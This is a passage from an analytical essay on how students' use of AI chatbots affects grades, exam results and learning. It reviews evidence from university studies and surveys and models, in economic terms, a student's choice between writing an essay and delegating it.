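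AI users who spent between 50 and 65 minutes on their homework did about as well on the exams as non-users who took the same time, and they got higher homework scores. They had been roughly average pupils before they started using AI, so greater ability probably doesn't explain the result. The platform recorded how long they worked but not what they asked, so we can't tell whether they were using AI as a tutor. Strömberg and colleagues do not claim that the extra time caused the better exam results. These pupils may have had stricter parents, or may have known more about how to learn with a chatbot. If so, making the other AI users spend an hour on their homework might achieve little.

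The finding fits the contrast between Middlebury and Barcaui's trial, since AI users fell behind only in the trial, where they had also spent less time on the task.

### Grades at a Texas university

Most university courses have no monthly closed-book exam to compare with coursework. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) instead used syllabuses and 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, where state law requires public universities to post their syllabuses online. He compared autumn semesters from 2018 to 2025.

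Chirikov had a language model list the tasks required in each course's August 2022 syllabus, written three months before ChatGPT came out, and calculated what share of them involved writing or coding. The average was 24%, almost all of it writing. He then used a difference-in-differences design to see whether grades rose more after 2022 in the courses with more of these tasks.

The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. Few courses are at either extreme, and for a course with the average amount of writing and coding, the estimate implies about 3 extra points. Across all the courses, the share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Most of the additional As seem to have replaced A-minuses and B-pluses, while the share of Ds and Fs hardly changed. Chirikov found no clear effect for coding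 alone because few of the courses required any, so in practice the result is about writing.

To test whether grades rose because students had become better writers, Chirikov compared courses by how much of the final grade came from take-home work. If students had improved, their grades should also have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams. In courses where take-home work counted for 30% of the grade or less, having more writing and coding made almost no difference to the share of As. Where take-home work counted for more, the effect of writing and coding was 16 points larger. Hausman and colleagues (2025), whom Chirikov cites, had already found that grades at an Israeli university rose in courses with home-based assessment once AI became available.

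This is good evidence that AI raised the marks of unsupervised work, but weaker evidence that students learned nothing from that work. A timed exam may not test the skills that go into a long essay, so a student could get better at writing essays without doing better on exams. Chirikov also had no data on who used AI or how. Grades would rise whether students revised their own drafts on a chatbot's advice or had it write the essay for them. Even those who revised their own drafts might know no more about the topic afterwards, like the students who revised with ChatGPT in Fan and colleagues' study.

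As a check, Chirikov repeated the analysis with oral presentations, where chatbots are less help, and found no significant rise in grades. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the one for writing.

### The economics course at Brown

In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave the students in his course on welfare economics and social choice a take-home midterm for the first time. A gunman had killed two students and wounded nine at Brown in December, and some students were anxious about sitting exams in a classroom. The exam was closed-book, so students were on their honour not to use notes or AI.

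The student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, reported in April that 40 of the 86 students had a perfect score (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams*, 2026). The average was 96, according to Gioino's *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (2026), whose headline is adapted from a remark by Serrano. The average in earlier years had been between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. One question had a short, direct proof, but dozens of students gave the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced when the graders gave it the question.

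Serrano told the class that the final would be in person and that he would count the midterm only if its scores resembled the final's. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more missed the final, according to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*. (Some reports give 27 dropouts, which seems to combine the two groups.) The other 59 averaged 48.6 on the three-hour exam (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*), and Gioino reports that 19 of them failed. Only two students scored within 10% of their midterm result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*. Serrano believes that at least 50 students cheated.

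Serrano had never taught more than 30 students in this course before, and enrolment had roughly tripled. He wonders whether the syllabus drew people in by promising take-home exams. A larger and less prepared class would help to explain why the final average was so far below those of earlier years, but not why the same class had averaged 96 in March. The loss of the best students doesn't explain the fall either. Of the 27 who dropped out or stayed away, 22 had perfect midterms, but the remaining 59 must still have averaged at least 93 on the midterm.

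Students also had unlimited time for the midterm but three hours for the final, and a final usually covers more material. For some, taking a classroom exam a few months after the shooting may have been an ordeal. These factors would lower scores on the final somewhat, but they wouldn't make dozens of students choose ChatGPT's odd proof.

Some students probably cheated on the midterm without AI. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams, with points lost on the same questions. Others could have looked at their notes. The gap between 96 and 48.6 therefore reflects every kind of forbidden help and differences between the exams, so nobody can say how much of it is due to AI.

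It is also unclear whether using AI on the midterm made anyone learn less. A student who knew that ChatGPT could answer the questions had little reason to study, but she may have signed up for the course because she didn't plan to study. Serrano's colleagues describe results closer to the Chinese ones. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson sees "perfect performance" on homework and poor performance on tests. Sylvia Kuo has seen exam scores fall over the past year in a course whose exam content has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade.

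The Brown gap in mathematical economics is probably a poor guide to coursework in history or literature. A correct proof can earn full marks whoever produced it, and a student who can't construct one in an exam may earn almost nothing. A generated essay, however, seldom gets a perfect mark, and a student who has read it with some care may remember enough to write a passable answer on the same topic.

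### Whether good marks could mislead students

Neither Strömberg and colleagues nor Chirikov had data on what students believed, and the reports from Brown contain only hints. Many of the students with perfect midterms left when they learned that the final would be in person. The obvious explanation is that they knew the scores were not really theirs, but they may also have feared an investigation or decided that a good grade was not worth the extra work. The 59 who stayed may have been more confident or simply needed the credit.

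The Chinese pupils got accurate reports on their unaided work every month, so they almost certainly noticed their exam scores falling, but they may have been wrong about the reason. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that a decline spread over six months is hard to connect with AI, particularly for pupils who take the effort of doing their own homework as a sign that they are learning badly. If so, they were the reverse of the Middlebury students, who judged the effect of AI more accurately than they judged their own scores. But Strömberg and colleagues did not ask the pupils, and some may have understood the cause and kept using AI because homework took a third less time.

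Students in the Texas courses had less information about how well they were doing. In a writing course with no exam, the grade is often the main information a student gets, and it comes from an expert who has read the work. Chirikov suggests that higher grades may lead students to overestimate what they have mastered and put too little effort into basic skills, but he inferred this from the grades and did not test it.

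A student could easily make this mistake. Suppose she would have earned a B-plus for an essay she wrote alone, with a comment that her argument was thin. She has a chatbot strengthen the argument and gets an A. Her teacher now tells her the work is excellent and no longer points out the weakness. If she wrote half of the essay, she may well give herself credit for more than half of the grade. A student who pasted in the whole essay has less reason to be fooled, but she may still think she could have written something similar if she'd had time.

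In the Chinese data, pupils who didn't use AI tended to score higher on exams if they had higher homework scores. But among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores tended to go with lower exam scores, so anyone who relied on those marks would have been misled. To find out whether students are actually misled, researchers would have to ask them to predict their exam scores when they know only their homework grades.

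## What students say about their own learning

The most detailed study of whether students think they understand the work they hand in is *Trained to stop learning*, by Wonkhe, a British website that covers higher education. In February and March 2026, Wonkhe surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK universities and colleges and ran focus groups with student representatives. It asked about learning and assessment in general before bringing up AI.

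Of these students, 38% said they sometimes hand in work that they could not fully explain without checking their sources again. Some 47% worried that their grades do not fully reflect what they know, and 59% worried that AI could reduce their critical thinking. Only 14% said they would feel anxious or worse if a tutor asked them to explain their last submission without notes.

None of these figures measures the share of students who think they are learning little. A student who wrote a careful essay in November may well need her notes to explain it in March. Students may also worry that their grades are too low rather than too high. Among disabled students, 67% felt that their grades did not reflect their knowledge, against 44% of other students, and the disabled students' comments suggest that the assessments suited them badly. The 59% were worried about what AI *could* do, and some of them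 did not use it.

In the focus groups, students nearly always said they remembered the main argument of their submitted work. They were less sure how the evidence supported it, and they almost never felt that the exact wording was theirs. A student who wrote about carbon capture might remember arguing that cost is the main obstacle, but forget how she answered the objection that government support would bring the cost down. An art history postgraduate told Wonkhe, "I remember the main argument, but not how I went about arguing it."

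The ChatGPT users in the MIT experiment had trouble remembering the wording of their essays, but this matters little because most students probably forget the wording before long anyway. A gap in their reasoning would be more serious, since teachers set essays largely to develop students' reasoning.

### Whether AI use explains the gap

Wonkhe found that AI use was far from the strongest predictor of the gap between submitting work and understanding it. The design of assessments was a stronger predictor. Students in the focus groups described the same gap in essays they wrote without AI. One humanities undergraduate had learned in seminars, where students had to defend their ideas, and saw the essay mainly as a chance to show off a writing style. A modern languages student often quoted sources without fully understanding them. Even so, about 91% of students in the survey were confident that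 essays show their real learning.

Wonkhe identified six uses of AI in the focus groups: finding sources, organising ideas the student already had, correcting code or calculations, explaining material at any hour, filling in background that students were wrongly assumed to have, and producing the assignment itself. Only the last is clearly delegation. If tutoring by AI improves understanding and delegation weakens it, the two effects could cancel out when researchers compare students who use AI with students who don't, so finding no difference wouldn't show that delegation is harmless.

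Students who already understand little may also turn to AI for help. Wonkhe used a statistical method to sort the students into four groups based on their answers. Two of the groups used AI equally often, and largely to understand material, but 71% of students in one were "very confident" that they understood their own work, compared with 15% in the other. The confident students had worked out what their courses required and used AI to do it faster, while the others seem to have used it because they were confused.

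A harder problem with self-reports is that students can misjudge what they understand. A student who delegated an essay and wrongly thinks she could explain it will tell Wonkhe that she understands it. If AI users failed to notice how little they had learned, like the Turkish pupils who used the standard chatbot, they might report no larger a gap than anyone else. We would therefore expect a weak link between AI use and the reported gap whether AI did little harm or did harm that students failed to notice.

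Wonkhe recruited respondents through students' unions that subscribe to its services, and student representatives are probably more engaged with their courses than most students. It acknowledges that it probably missed struggling students who have withdrawn from university life. It concludes that AI has widened the gap between students' work and their understanding, but it surveyed students only once and has no figure from before chatbots for comparison.

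The correlations Wonkhe reports have more than one possible explanation, and at least one of the correlations may not hold elsewhere. Among students who strongly agreed that they felt part of a community at university, 51% did not use AI for assessments, compared with 33% of those who strongly disagreed. Wonkhe suggests that students who feel they belong have less need of AI. But HEPI's *How can evolving student attitudes inform institutional Gen-AI initiatives?* reports a 2025 survey with the opposite pattern, in which 67% of students who felt they belonged had used AI for assignments or study, compared with 47% of those who did not feel they belonged.

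### Time pressure and family background

Wonkhe's *Appendix* compares students by income and schooling. Students eligible for bursaries or other means-tested funding were nine percentage points less likely than others to use AI on assessed work. The ones who did use it were much more likely to be short of time.

| Answer | Less advantaged students | More advantaged students |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure is a major factor in how they use AI | 40% of bursary-eligible AI users | 17% of other AI users |
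| The difficulty of the assignment is a major factor | 40% of bursary-eligible AI users | 13% of other AI users |
| They use AI to understand concepts or materials | 17% of those eligible for means-tested funding | 32% of those not eligible |
| AI helps them learn more effectively | 34% from state schools and further education colleges | 66% from private or grammar schools |
| They worry about whether AI would undermine their learning | 56% from state schools and further education colleges | 25% from private schools |

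Better-off students more often used AI to understand their material, and students from private and grammar schools were more likely to say it helped them learn. Poorer students most often used it to plan and produce work. These answers would make sense if students had a rough idea of what AI was doing for them.

But privately educated students may also judge themselves more generously. In the same survey, 79% of them said they would feel confident explaining their AI use to a tutor, compared with 60% of students from state schools and further education colleges. Few British students attended private schools, and Wonkhe does not give the number in each group, so some of these percentages may come from a small number of people.

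### Students who think they are learning

In the HEPI survey, Stephenson and Armstrong found that 49% of undergraduates thought AI had made their student experience better, 16% thought it had made it worse, and 35% saw no significant effect. Student experience covers more than learning, so the 49% is not the share who think AI helps them learn. Some of them wrote that they now understood concepts they couldn't understand before, but others were pleased to have more time for friends and hobbies. Some of the 16% worried about their own thinking, while others complained about false accusations of cheating, harder exams or the job market.

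Students who say they learn with AI mostly describe using it as a tutor. A mathematics undergraduate told Wonkhe that AI had pointed out a missing instruction while she was building a graph, and that she now remembered it. An aerospace engineering student asked ChatGPT to pose questions and withhold the solutions, much as the tutor version did in the Turkish experiment. These students could well be right, since access to AI raised test scores at Middlebury, where most AI users had the chatbot explain things.

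A student with dyslexia used Microsoft's Copilot to build the framework for a 6,000-word dissertation, then wrote within it. She said she understood the work better than she would have without AI, and that Copilot's rephrasing made things stick in her mind. Her claim is harder to judge. A clear structure may have freed her to concentrate on the content, but people also feel they remember text better when it is easier to read, whether or not they do. Only a test without AI could show whether she had learned more or just felt that she had.

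### Students who doubt it

Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) summarises feedback on AI that 147 undergraduates and 276 graduate and medical students gave in October 2025, about five months before the take-home midterm in Serrano's economics course. AI's effect on their learning concerned 88% of the undergraduates and 73% of the graduate and medical students. Some 41% of the undergraduates and 54% of the others also used AI at least weekly to learn new material or skills, as opposed to completing assignments.

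Even among undergraduates who used AI every day, 78% were concerned that it would reduce long-term learning and 66% that it would harm their cognitive capacity. Brown University warns against treating these students as a representative sample, because anyone could fill in the feedback form. There must also have been fewer than about 80 daily users, since only 56% of the undergraduates used AI at least weekly.

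People often keep up habits they think are bad for them, so students can use chatbots daily and still worry about it. Some may feel they have little choice. Michael Littman, the computer scientist who co-chaired Brown's committee, said in an interview with Brown University (2026) that many students feared being forced to use a tool that might harm their thinking. Others may have worried about students in general rather than themselves. The form did not ask how much they had learned from a particular piece of work.

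A second-year history undergraduate told Wonkhe that she could not see what argument a compulsory essay on historiography called for, so she asked Copilot what the answer should look like and "basically wrote around that". She said, "I don't think I learned anything." A computing student told Wonkhe they had used AI "on autopilot" for an assignment. They rated their confidence in explaining it at four or five, and had not received a good mark.

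In Wonkhe's study, one postgraduate described a friend, an international student, who had worked hard without AI and received a lower second, a middling result in the British system. The friend then started using AI and got good grades, but was not sure whether they had learned anything. The story is second-hand, and nobody tested what the friend knew.

In May 2025 New York magazine published *Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College*, for which James Walsh interviewed students about their use of AI. One of them, Daniel, said AI had made him more curious because he could get a thorough answer to any question. But when he used it for homework, he often wondered whether he would have learned much more by working things out himself. Contractor and Reyes asked their students to make the same comparison between learning with AI and learning without it, which students can rarely check in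 ordinary coursework.

Wendy, a first-year finance student, had a chatbot outline a five-page essay with topic sentences and bullet points, then filled it in herself, according to an extract in Longreads (2025). She got a good grade. She wrote her own sentences, but the chatbot supplied much of the argument, which is the part of an essay that students in Wonkhe's focus groups were most likely to remember.

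Wendy told Walsh that she liked writing and that planning an essay teaches you a lot, because you have to decide on a thesis and on what goes in each paragraph. She also said that AI "could take away that critical-thinking part", according to The Verge. But she would rather have the good grades. Her account fits the prediction that students know what they are giving up, though Walsh did not test what Wendy remembered.

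Some students act on their doubts. A computer science undergraduate told Wonkhe that he writes every final report himself so that his skills don't atrophy. He lets AI write some of his code, but he tries to understand the code and corrects mistakes by hand instead of asking the AI to try again.

### Students who do not mind

Chungin "Roy" Lee told Walsh that AI had written about 80% of every essay he handed in at Columbia University, according to Slashdot's *Is Everyone Using AI to Cheat Their Way Through College?* He called most college assignments irrelevant. When Walsh asked why he had gone to such trouble to get into Columbia, Lee said it was the best place to meet a co-founder and a wife.

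Lee was not deceived about how much he was learning, because he had not come to college to learn. But he is hardly a typical student. He went on to build software that helps people cheat in job interviews and exams, so he stands to profit if delegating work to AI seems normal.

The more typical student is indifferent to particular courses rather than to learning as a whole. A finance postgraduate with an average mark of 80%, very high for a British university, told Wonkhe that in subjects he dislikes he uses AI as much as possible and only checks the output for errors and bias. In modules he cares about, he uses it just for brainstorming. A business student let AI do the working in a compulsory statistics module and then formatted it to look like her own, because she thought she would never need statistics. She may be wrong about that, but she would be misjudging her future needs rather than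 how much statistics she had learned.

The survey results also suggest that students delegate more when a course bores them. According to Wonkhe, 13.8% of students who said their course was "not very often" intellectually stimulating used AI for drafting and writing, against 6.0% of those who found it stimulating "very often". Alternatively, students who delegate may find their courses duller because they do less of the thinking.

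No survey question measures how many students do not mind learning less. When Wonkhe asked students what they consider when deciding how to use AI, ethics and the value for their learning ranked far above the risk of detection. This suggests that most students do mind, but some may have answered that way because it makes them look good.

About 42% of undergraduates told Stephenson and Armstrong that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of arts and humanities students said so. This suggests that students in the subjects that rely most on essays are less likely than others to think they can get a good mark without doing the work.

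### Why surveys understate delegation

Surveys give different figures for how many students use AI at all. HEPI's figure for assessed work was 94%, but YouGov's *How are UK students really using AI?* reports that 66% of more than 1,000 UK undergraduates had used it for their degree. HEPI listed specific uses, which may have reminded students of times they had forgotten or hadn't thought of as using AI. Figures for how many have AI write their essays are probably even less reliable, since students have reason to hide it.

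*Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) covers a larger survey, of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities, by Stephen Gow, an independent researcher, and three academics at Edinburgh Napier University. About a third of the students did not use AI in their studies. Of those who did, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, while 5.2% admitted using it most or all of the time when they knew it was forbidden. Just over a quarter fell somewhere in between.

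Several readers of Times Higher Education doubted these answers because students who break the rules may also lie about it. Even honest answers would not show how many students have chatbots write their essays, since students can do so without breaking any rules in courses that don't ban it. Brown University reported that more than half of almost 3,000 of its syllabuses from 2023 to 2025 did not mention AI.

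Students may keep quiet even about permitted uses of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that many avoid asking teachers what is allowed, because admitting to any use could mark them as cheaters. An anonymous survey carries less risk, but a student who is used to hiding her AI use may not trust a promise of anonymity.

Some students who delegate their essays to chatbots don't think they are doing so. Fortune (2026) explains this with what the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called "techniques of neutralization", the excuses people make for breaking rules they accept. A student might tell herself that everyone cheats or that the teacher doesn't care, and still see herself as honest. Wendy told Walsh that she was against cheating and against copying and pasting, shortly before she described how a chatbot had planned her essay.

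Because of how HEPI worded its questions, its 12% figure for including AI-generated text directly also misses some very heavy delegation. Wendy could truthfully say she had never done this, since she wrote the sentences herself. Lee could say the same of his essays because he added what he called the finishing touches, and he would count among the 25% who edited generated text before including it.

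The students who delegate most may also be the least likely to fill in a survey from their students' union. All of these biases lower the figures for delegation, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why surveys cannot show whether students are right

To test whether students judge their learning accurately, researchers have to compare what students say with what they can do. Among Wonkhe's students, 38% said they sometimes could not explain their work. That figure may be too low, because students who overestimate their understanding would say that they could. It may also be too high, because the Middlebury students underestimated their own test scores, and equally modest students might tell Wonkhe that they could not explain work they understood well.

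A PhD student in art and design told Wonkhe that she had asked ChatGPT to help draft a short presentation on a topic she had worked on at length. On the day, she felt anxious and could not remember her script or even her topic, and she realised that she "had depended on GPT to know for me". She prepared the next presentation without it and felt much more confident. If Wonkhe had surveyed her the day before the first presentation, she might have said she could explain her work.

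Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment that measured medical students' confidence and skill as they worked through virtual patient cases, with or without an AI tool for diagnosis and with or without feedback. Students with both the tool and feedback did best. Those with the tool but no feedback did worst, behind even the students with neither, yet they were the most confident of the four groups, so their confidence was a poor guide to their skill. The HEPI summary does not give the number of students, and diagnosing a patient is very different from writing an essay.

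## Weighing time saved now against skills gained later

Even a student who knows how little a generated essay will teach her has to decide whether writing her own is worth an evening. That depends on how much effort she would save, how much the learning would be worth to her later, and how heavily she weighs later benefits against effort tonight. A student who misjudges how much she would learn from the chatbot's essay can choose wrongly without being lazy or indifferent.

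### Three students and one essay

In this invented example, Ruth, Owen and Dina each have an essay due on Thursday. Writing it takes 7 more units of effort than having a chatbot write it. The mark will be the same either way, and a student who uses the chatbot learns nothing.

Ruth values what she would learn from writing the essay at 4 units. Writing it would mean giving up 7 units to gain 4, so she has a chatbot write it. She would have made the same choice a week earlier.

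Owen values the learning at 10 units, but he has present bias, meaning he gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Economists often model this by multiplying everything that comes later by a fraction, here 0.6. On Monday, the effort and the learning are both in the future, so he counts them as 4.2 and 6 and plans to write the essay. On Thursday night, the effort counts as the full 7 but the learning still counts as only 6, so he opens the chatbot.

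Dina also values the learning at 10 units and has no present bias. She delegates because she mistakenly believes that reading the chatbot's essay will give her 9 of the 10 units, so that writing her own would gain her only 1 more unit for 7 units of effort.

| Student | What writing seems to be worth on the night | Extra effort | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 7 | An essay that is worth more to her |
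| Owen | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 7 | Something that holds him to his plan |
| Dina | 10 − 9 = 1 | 7 | Proof of how little she learns by delegating |

A student writes the essay herself when b × L × (1 − k) is greater than C, where b is the weight she gives to later benefits, L is the later value of the learning, k is the share of the learning she thinks she keeps when she delegates, and C is the extra effort of writing. Ruth has a low L, Owen a low b and Dina a high k.

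A remedy that works for one student may be useless for the others. Owen already knows that he will learn nothing from the chatbot, so telling him doesn't help. Blocking it on Thursday night would help him, and he might ask for the block on Monday. But Dina would see no point in it, and Ruth would be 3 units worse off. A test without the chatbot could change Dina's mind, because she would write the essay herself if she thought that using the chatbot would leave her with fewer than 3 of the 10 units. If the learning really is worth 4 units to Ruth, she is right to delegate until she is assigned a better essay.

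Many students probably have both problems. A student who weights later benefits at 0.8, and thinks she would keep 2 of the 10 units by delegating, sees a gain of 6.4 from writing the essay, so she delegates. Fixing either problem would raise the gain she sees to 8, and she would write it herself.

The 7 units could measure mental strain rather than hours. In *The Perfect Cheating Machine?*, Newport describes watching a graduate student he calls Chris use ChatGPT on an anthropology paper. Chris rarely used the text it produced and didn't seem to work any faster, but the chatbot made writing less of a mental strain. A later deadline would do little for him, but it might do more for the students on bursaries in Wonkhe's survey, who were more often short of time.

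### Whether students give in on the night

Nobody appears to have measured present bias directly in students' use of AI. Researchers could test for it by asking students several days before a deadline whether they intend to write or delegate, then checking what they do when the deadline arrives. Students who switched to delegating without learning anything new about the task would be behaving like Owen. Researchers could also offer to lock the chatbot in advance, which would help identify students like Owen because students like Ruth and Dina would have no reason to accept.

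The closest evidence comes from *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026). In the study, run in autumn 2025, students in a 217-student Python course at an American university wrote their own rules for using AI, such as working on a problem for half an hour before asking for help. Nobody enforced the rules. Of the 185 students who completed the final reflection, 21 (11%) said they had abandoned their rules under pressure, sometimes because they had started an assignment too late. Another 23 said they forgot about the rules between reflections.

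Some of the 21 may have found the work harder than they expected. A student who plans for 7 units of effort and finds that the essay takes 12 can change her mind without any present bias. But one student in the course suggested a time limit on AI use, like the limits people set on their phones, which is what Owen would want. Another sounded like Ruth: "I rather get the points and not understand".

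*How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) found similar regrets. Students had about three weeks for an essay that most said took a couple of days, but many put it off or had other work to do. Around half said time pressure influenced how they used AI, and some of them felt they had lost a chance to learn.

Present bias also makes people put off work, so if it were the main reason for taking shortcuts, procrastinators should take more of them. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) found no sign that procrastinators were more likely than other students to use the "See Solution" button in their AI teaching assistant, though some students blamed a lack of self-control for using it.

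There is stronger evidence that students are present-biased in general. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income high-school students in China, and their measures of how students weighed present against future rewards predicted academic performance. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that present bias was widespread among students doing effortful tasks. Many of them wanted to set their own deadlines, but deadlines did not raise the share of tasks they completed. Present-biased students procrastinated over a single task but controlled themselves when tasks were repeated, which may be a reason to set several short essays instead of one long one.

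Firmer commitments may work better. *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2023) found that an app that helps students stay off their phones in class improved their focus and attendance. Giving up a chatbot for an evening is harder than giving up a phone in class, since a student may also need the chatbot for explanations.

Delegating can also make the next essay harder. In *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?*, Shirky (2025) quotes a Reddit post, apparently by a final-year student at New York University. The student reported being unable to go ten seconds on an assignment without ChatGPT and wrote, "I know I am learning NOTHING, but I am too far behind now". Suppose each essay a student delegates adds 1 unit to the effort of writing the next, because she has missed the practice. After she has delegated four, writing the next one takes 11 units of effort for learning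 worth 10. From then on, delegating is the better choice each time, even if she has no present bias, but she would have been better off if she had never started.

### What a grade is worth without the work

Economists have two main explanations for why graduates earn more. In the human capital account, students learn skills that make them more productive, and employers pay for those skills. In the signalling account, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they know a degree takes more effort for less able people to earn, so they treat it as a sign of ability. The degree is then worth having even if the course taught nothing useful. Both can be partly true of the same degree.

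Before chatbots, as Contractor and Reyes point out, even a student who cared only about grades had to do the work, so she could mostly ignore whether employers valued her skills or the degree itself. Now she can get the grade without the skill. If employers mainly pay for skills, she will be worse off later because she lacks skills her transcript implies she has. If the degree is mainly a signal, she gets nearly all of the benefit for very little effort, as long as employers still trust grades.

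Employers trust grades only because good grades are hard for weaker students to get. A student who has a chatbot write her essays improves her own transcript but makes everyone's slightly less informative. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models what happens when many people do this. In the model, people know their own ability, but employers see only the work people submit, and anyone can buy AI output and pass it off as their own.

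Even without AI, people in the model work harder than they would if employers could see their ability, because each has to stand out from people who are slightly less able. Once less able people can buy some of their output from AI, more able people have to submit more to stay ahead. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able end up working harder than before. If the submitted work has no value in itself, as with most student essays, access to AI helps nobody and hurts many people in the equilibrium where employers can still tell people apart. As the price of AI approaches zero, effort collapses and more able people no longer earn more.

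Chatbots cost students little or nothing, so the model's low-cost case is probably more relevant. But the model has other equilibria, and it leaves out supervised exams, which give employers some information that students can't buy.

Data on job applications support the general idea. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before chatbots, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After chatbots arrived, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

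In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that when a website gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to work histories. A degree should lose its value as a signal more slowly than a cover letter, because it combines years of grades, some from supervised exams. But if employers discount grades in the same way, students who had chatbots write their essays will have given up the skill for a signal that is losing its value, and students who wrote their own will need another way to show they have the skill.

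### Whether the learning is worth having

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended choices like Ruth's in May 2025, in a commentary on James Walsh's article about cheating. He argued that using AI to learn is better than refusing to use it, while using AI to avoid learning may be better or worse than refusing, depending on what the learning is worth. If it is worthless enough, he argued, avoiding it is better even than learning it efficiently with AI, because any effort would be wasted.

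He also thinks much coursework is worthless and that school essays reward a set form rather than thought. He believes Wendy, who let a chatbot plan her essay for the sake of her grade, was responding sensibly to a system that punished her for thinking. His children's school told him that the children needed homework to prepare them for more homework. He would mostly welcome it if cheating destroyed the value of degrees.

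The first part of his argument is hard to dispute, since it only claims that L can be smaller than C. He supports the second part mainly with anecdotes and his own experience of school. He also weakens it by conceding that, apart from social life and signalling, a college mainly provides a timetable of classes, exams and assignments that makes students do the work. A student who needs that pressure resembles Owen more than Ruth. If students stop working once a chatbot removes the pressure, that doesn't show the work was worthless.

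The usual reply to Mowshowitz is that students struggle to judge the value of an assignment in advance. A student who has never defended a claim about the cost of carbon capture can't easily tell which later problems the practice would help her with. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) describes engineering students in India who learned how to use AI from one another but said nobody taught them what to learn for work. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a survey by the pollster Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a charity, in which 88% of American students thought their degrees would be enough to go straight into a job, while 70% of employers said recent graduates needed moderate or significant extra training.

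That gap doesn't show that students undervalue essays specifically, and employers have an interest in saying that someone else should have done the training. Teachers can also be wrong, since they chose careers in which essays matter and few have worked in the jobs their students will take. So the reply gives students a reason to doubt their own judgement, but no strong reason to accept a teacher's.

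Suppose Ruth can't tell whether the learning is worth 4 units or 10. She loses 3 units if she writes and it is worth 4, and also loses 3 if she delegates and it is worth 10. Because these losses are equal, she should write only if she thinks 10 is more likely. But by writing one essay, she may also find out how much she learns from that kind of essay, and she can stop if she learns nothing. She can't find this out if she delegates from the start, which is a good reason to write at least the first few essays in a new subject.

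### The forklift at the gym

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang says using ChatGPT to complete tasks is like taking a forklift to the gym. People lift weights to get stronger, not because the weights need moving. Similarly, a teacher has no use for another 500 words on carbon capture. Shirky, who makes a similar comparison, says a student's assignment has an economic value of about zero dollars.

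The gym comparison explains why a better essay may not benefit the student. But people usually choose to go to a gym, and nobody there gives them a grade that employers will read. If gyms awarded valuable certificates for the total weight moved, some members would use forklifts to move it. One student told a professor that he was asking her to go from point A to point B, and asked why she wouldn't use a car. Her argument works if she only needs to arrive, and a grade can make an assignment look that way.

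Students may not know that they haven't learned, as the Turkish pupils with the standard chatbot showed, whereas someone who drives a forklift knows that she hasn't exercised. The forklift comparison therefore fits Owen but not Dina. It also leaves out students who use a chatbot as a tutor, which is more like having a trainer correct their grip while they do the lifting.

The comparison also assumes that strength is worth having. Forklifts made strong arms much less valuable in a warehouse, and most people who lift weights today do it for their health or for pleasure. Chatbots could similarly make writing skill less valuable at work. Students would still have reasons to practise, but practising might not lead to a higher salary.

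### When classmates delegate

A student who values the learning properly, sticks to her plans and knows what she would learn from a chatbot may still have one write her essay because her classmates do. Suppose, as before, that everyone gains 10 units from the learning and loses 7 to the effort, but that chatbots write better essays than the students can. Students who use chatbots then rank above classmates who write their own essays, and the difference in rank is worth 4 units.

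| | If her classmates write | If her classmates delegate |
|---|---|---|
| She writes | 3 | −1 |
| She delegates | 4 | 0 |

A student gains 1 unit by delegating her essay, whatever her classmates do. But if everyone delegates, each student gets 0 instead of the 3 they would each have had if nobody did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Front Porch Republic's *The Student's Dilemma* (2024) applied the term to students' choices about AI. These students need a rule that binds everyone. Better information would not help them, because none of them is mistaken. The dilemma disappears if generated essays get no better marks than the students' own, and it is weaker where teachers don't rank students against each other.

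The best evidence for this kind of pressure comes from parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked 1,992 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading chatbot for their child's education. Some received the subscription or a cash bonus depending on their answer, which gave parents a reason to answer honestly. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did.

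In one of the experiments, some parents read about the poor exam results of the Turkish pupils who had practised with the standard chatbot. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but they would pay just as much for the subscription. They were also more likely to support a ban, with 57% preferring that no student use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. This is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, though a parent who buys a subscription may expect the child to use it as a tutor, and undergraduates make these choices for themselves.

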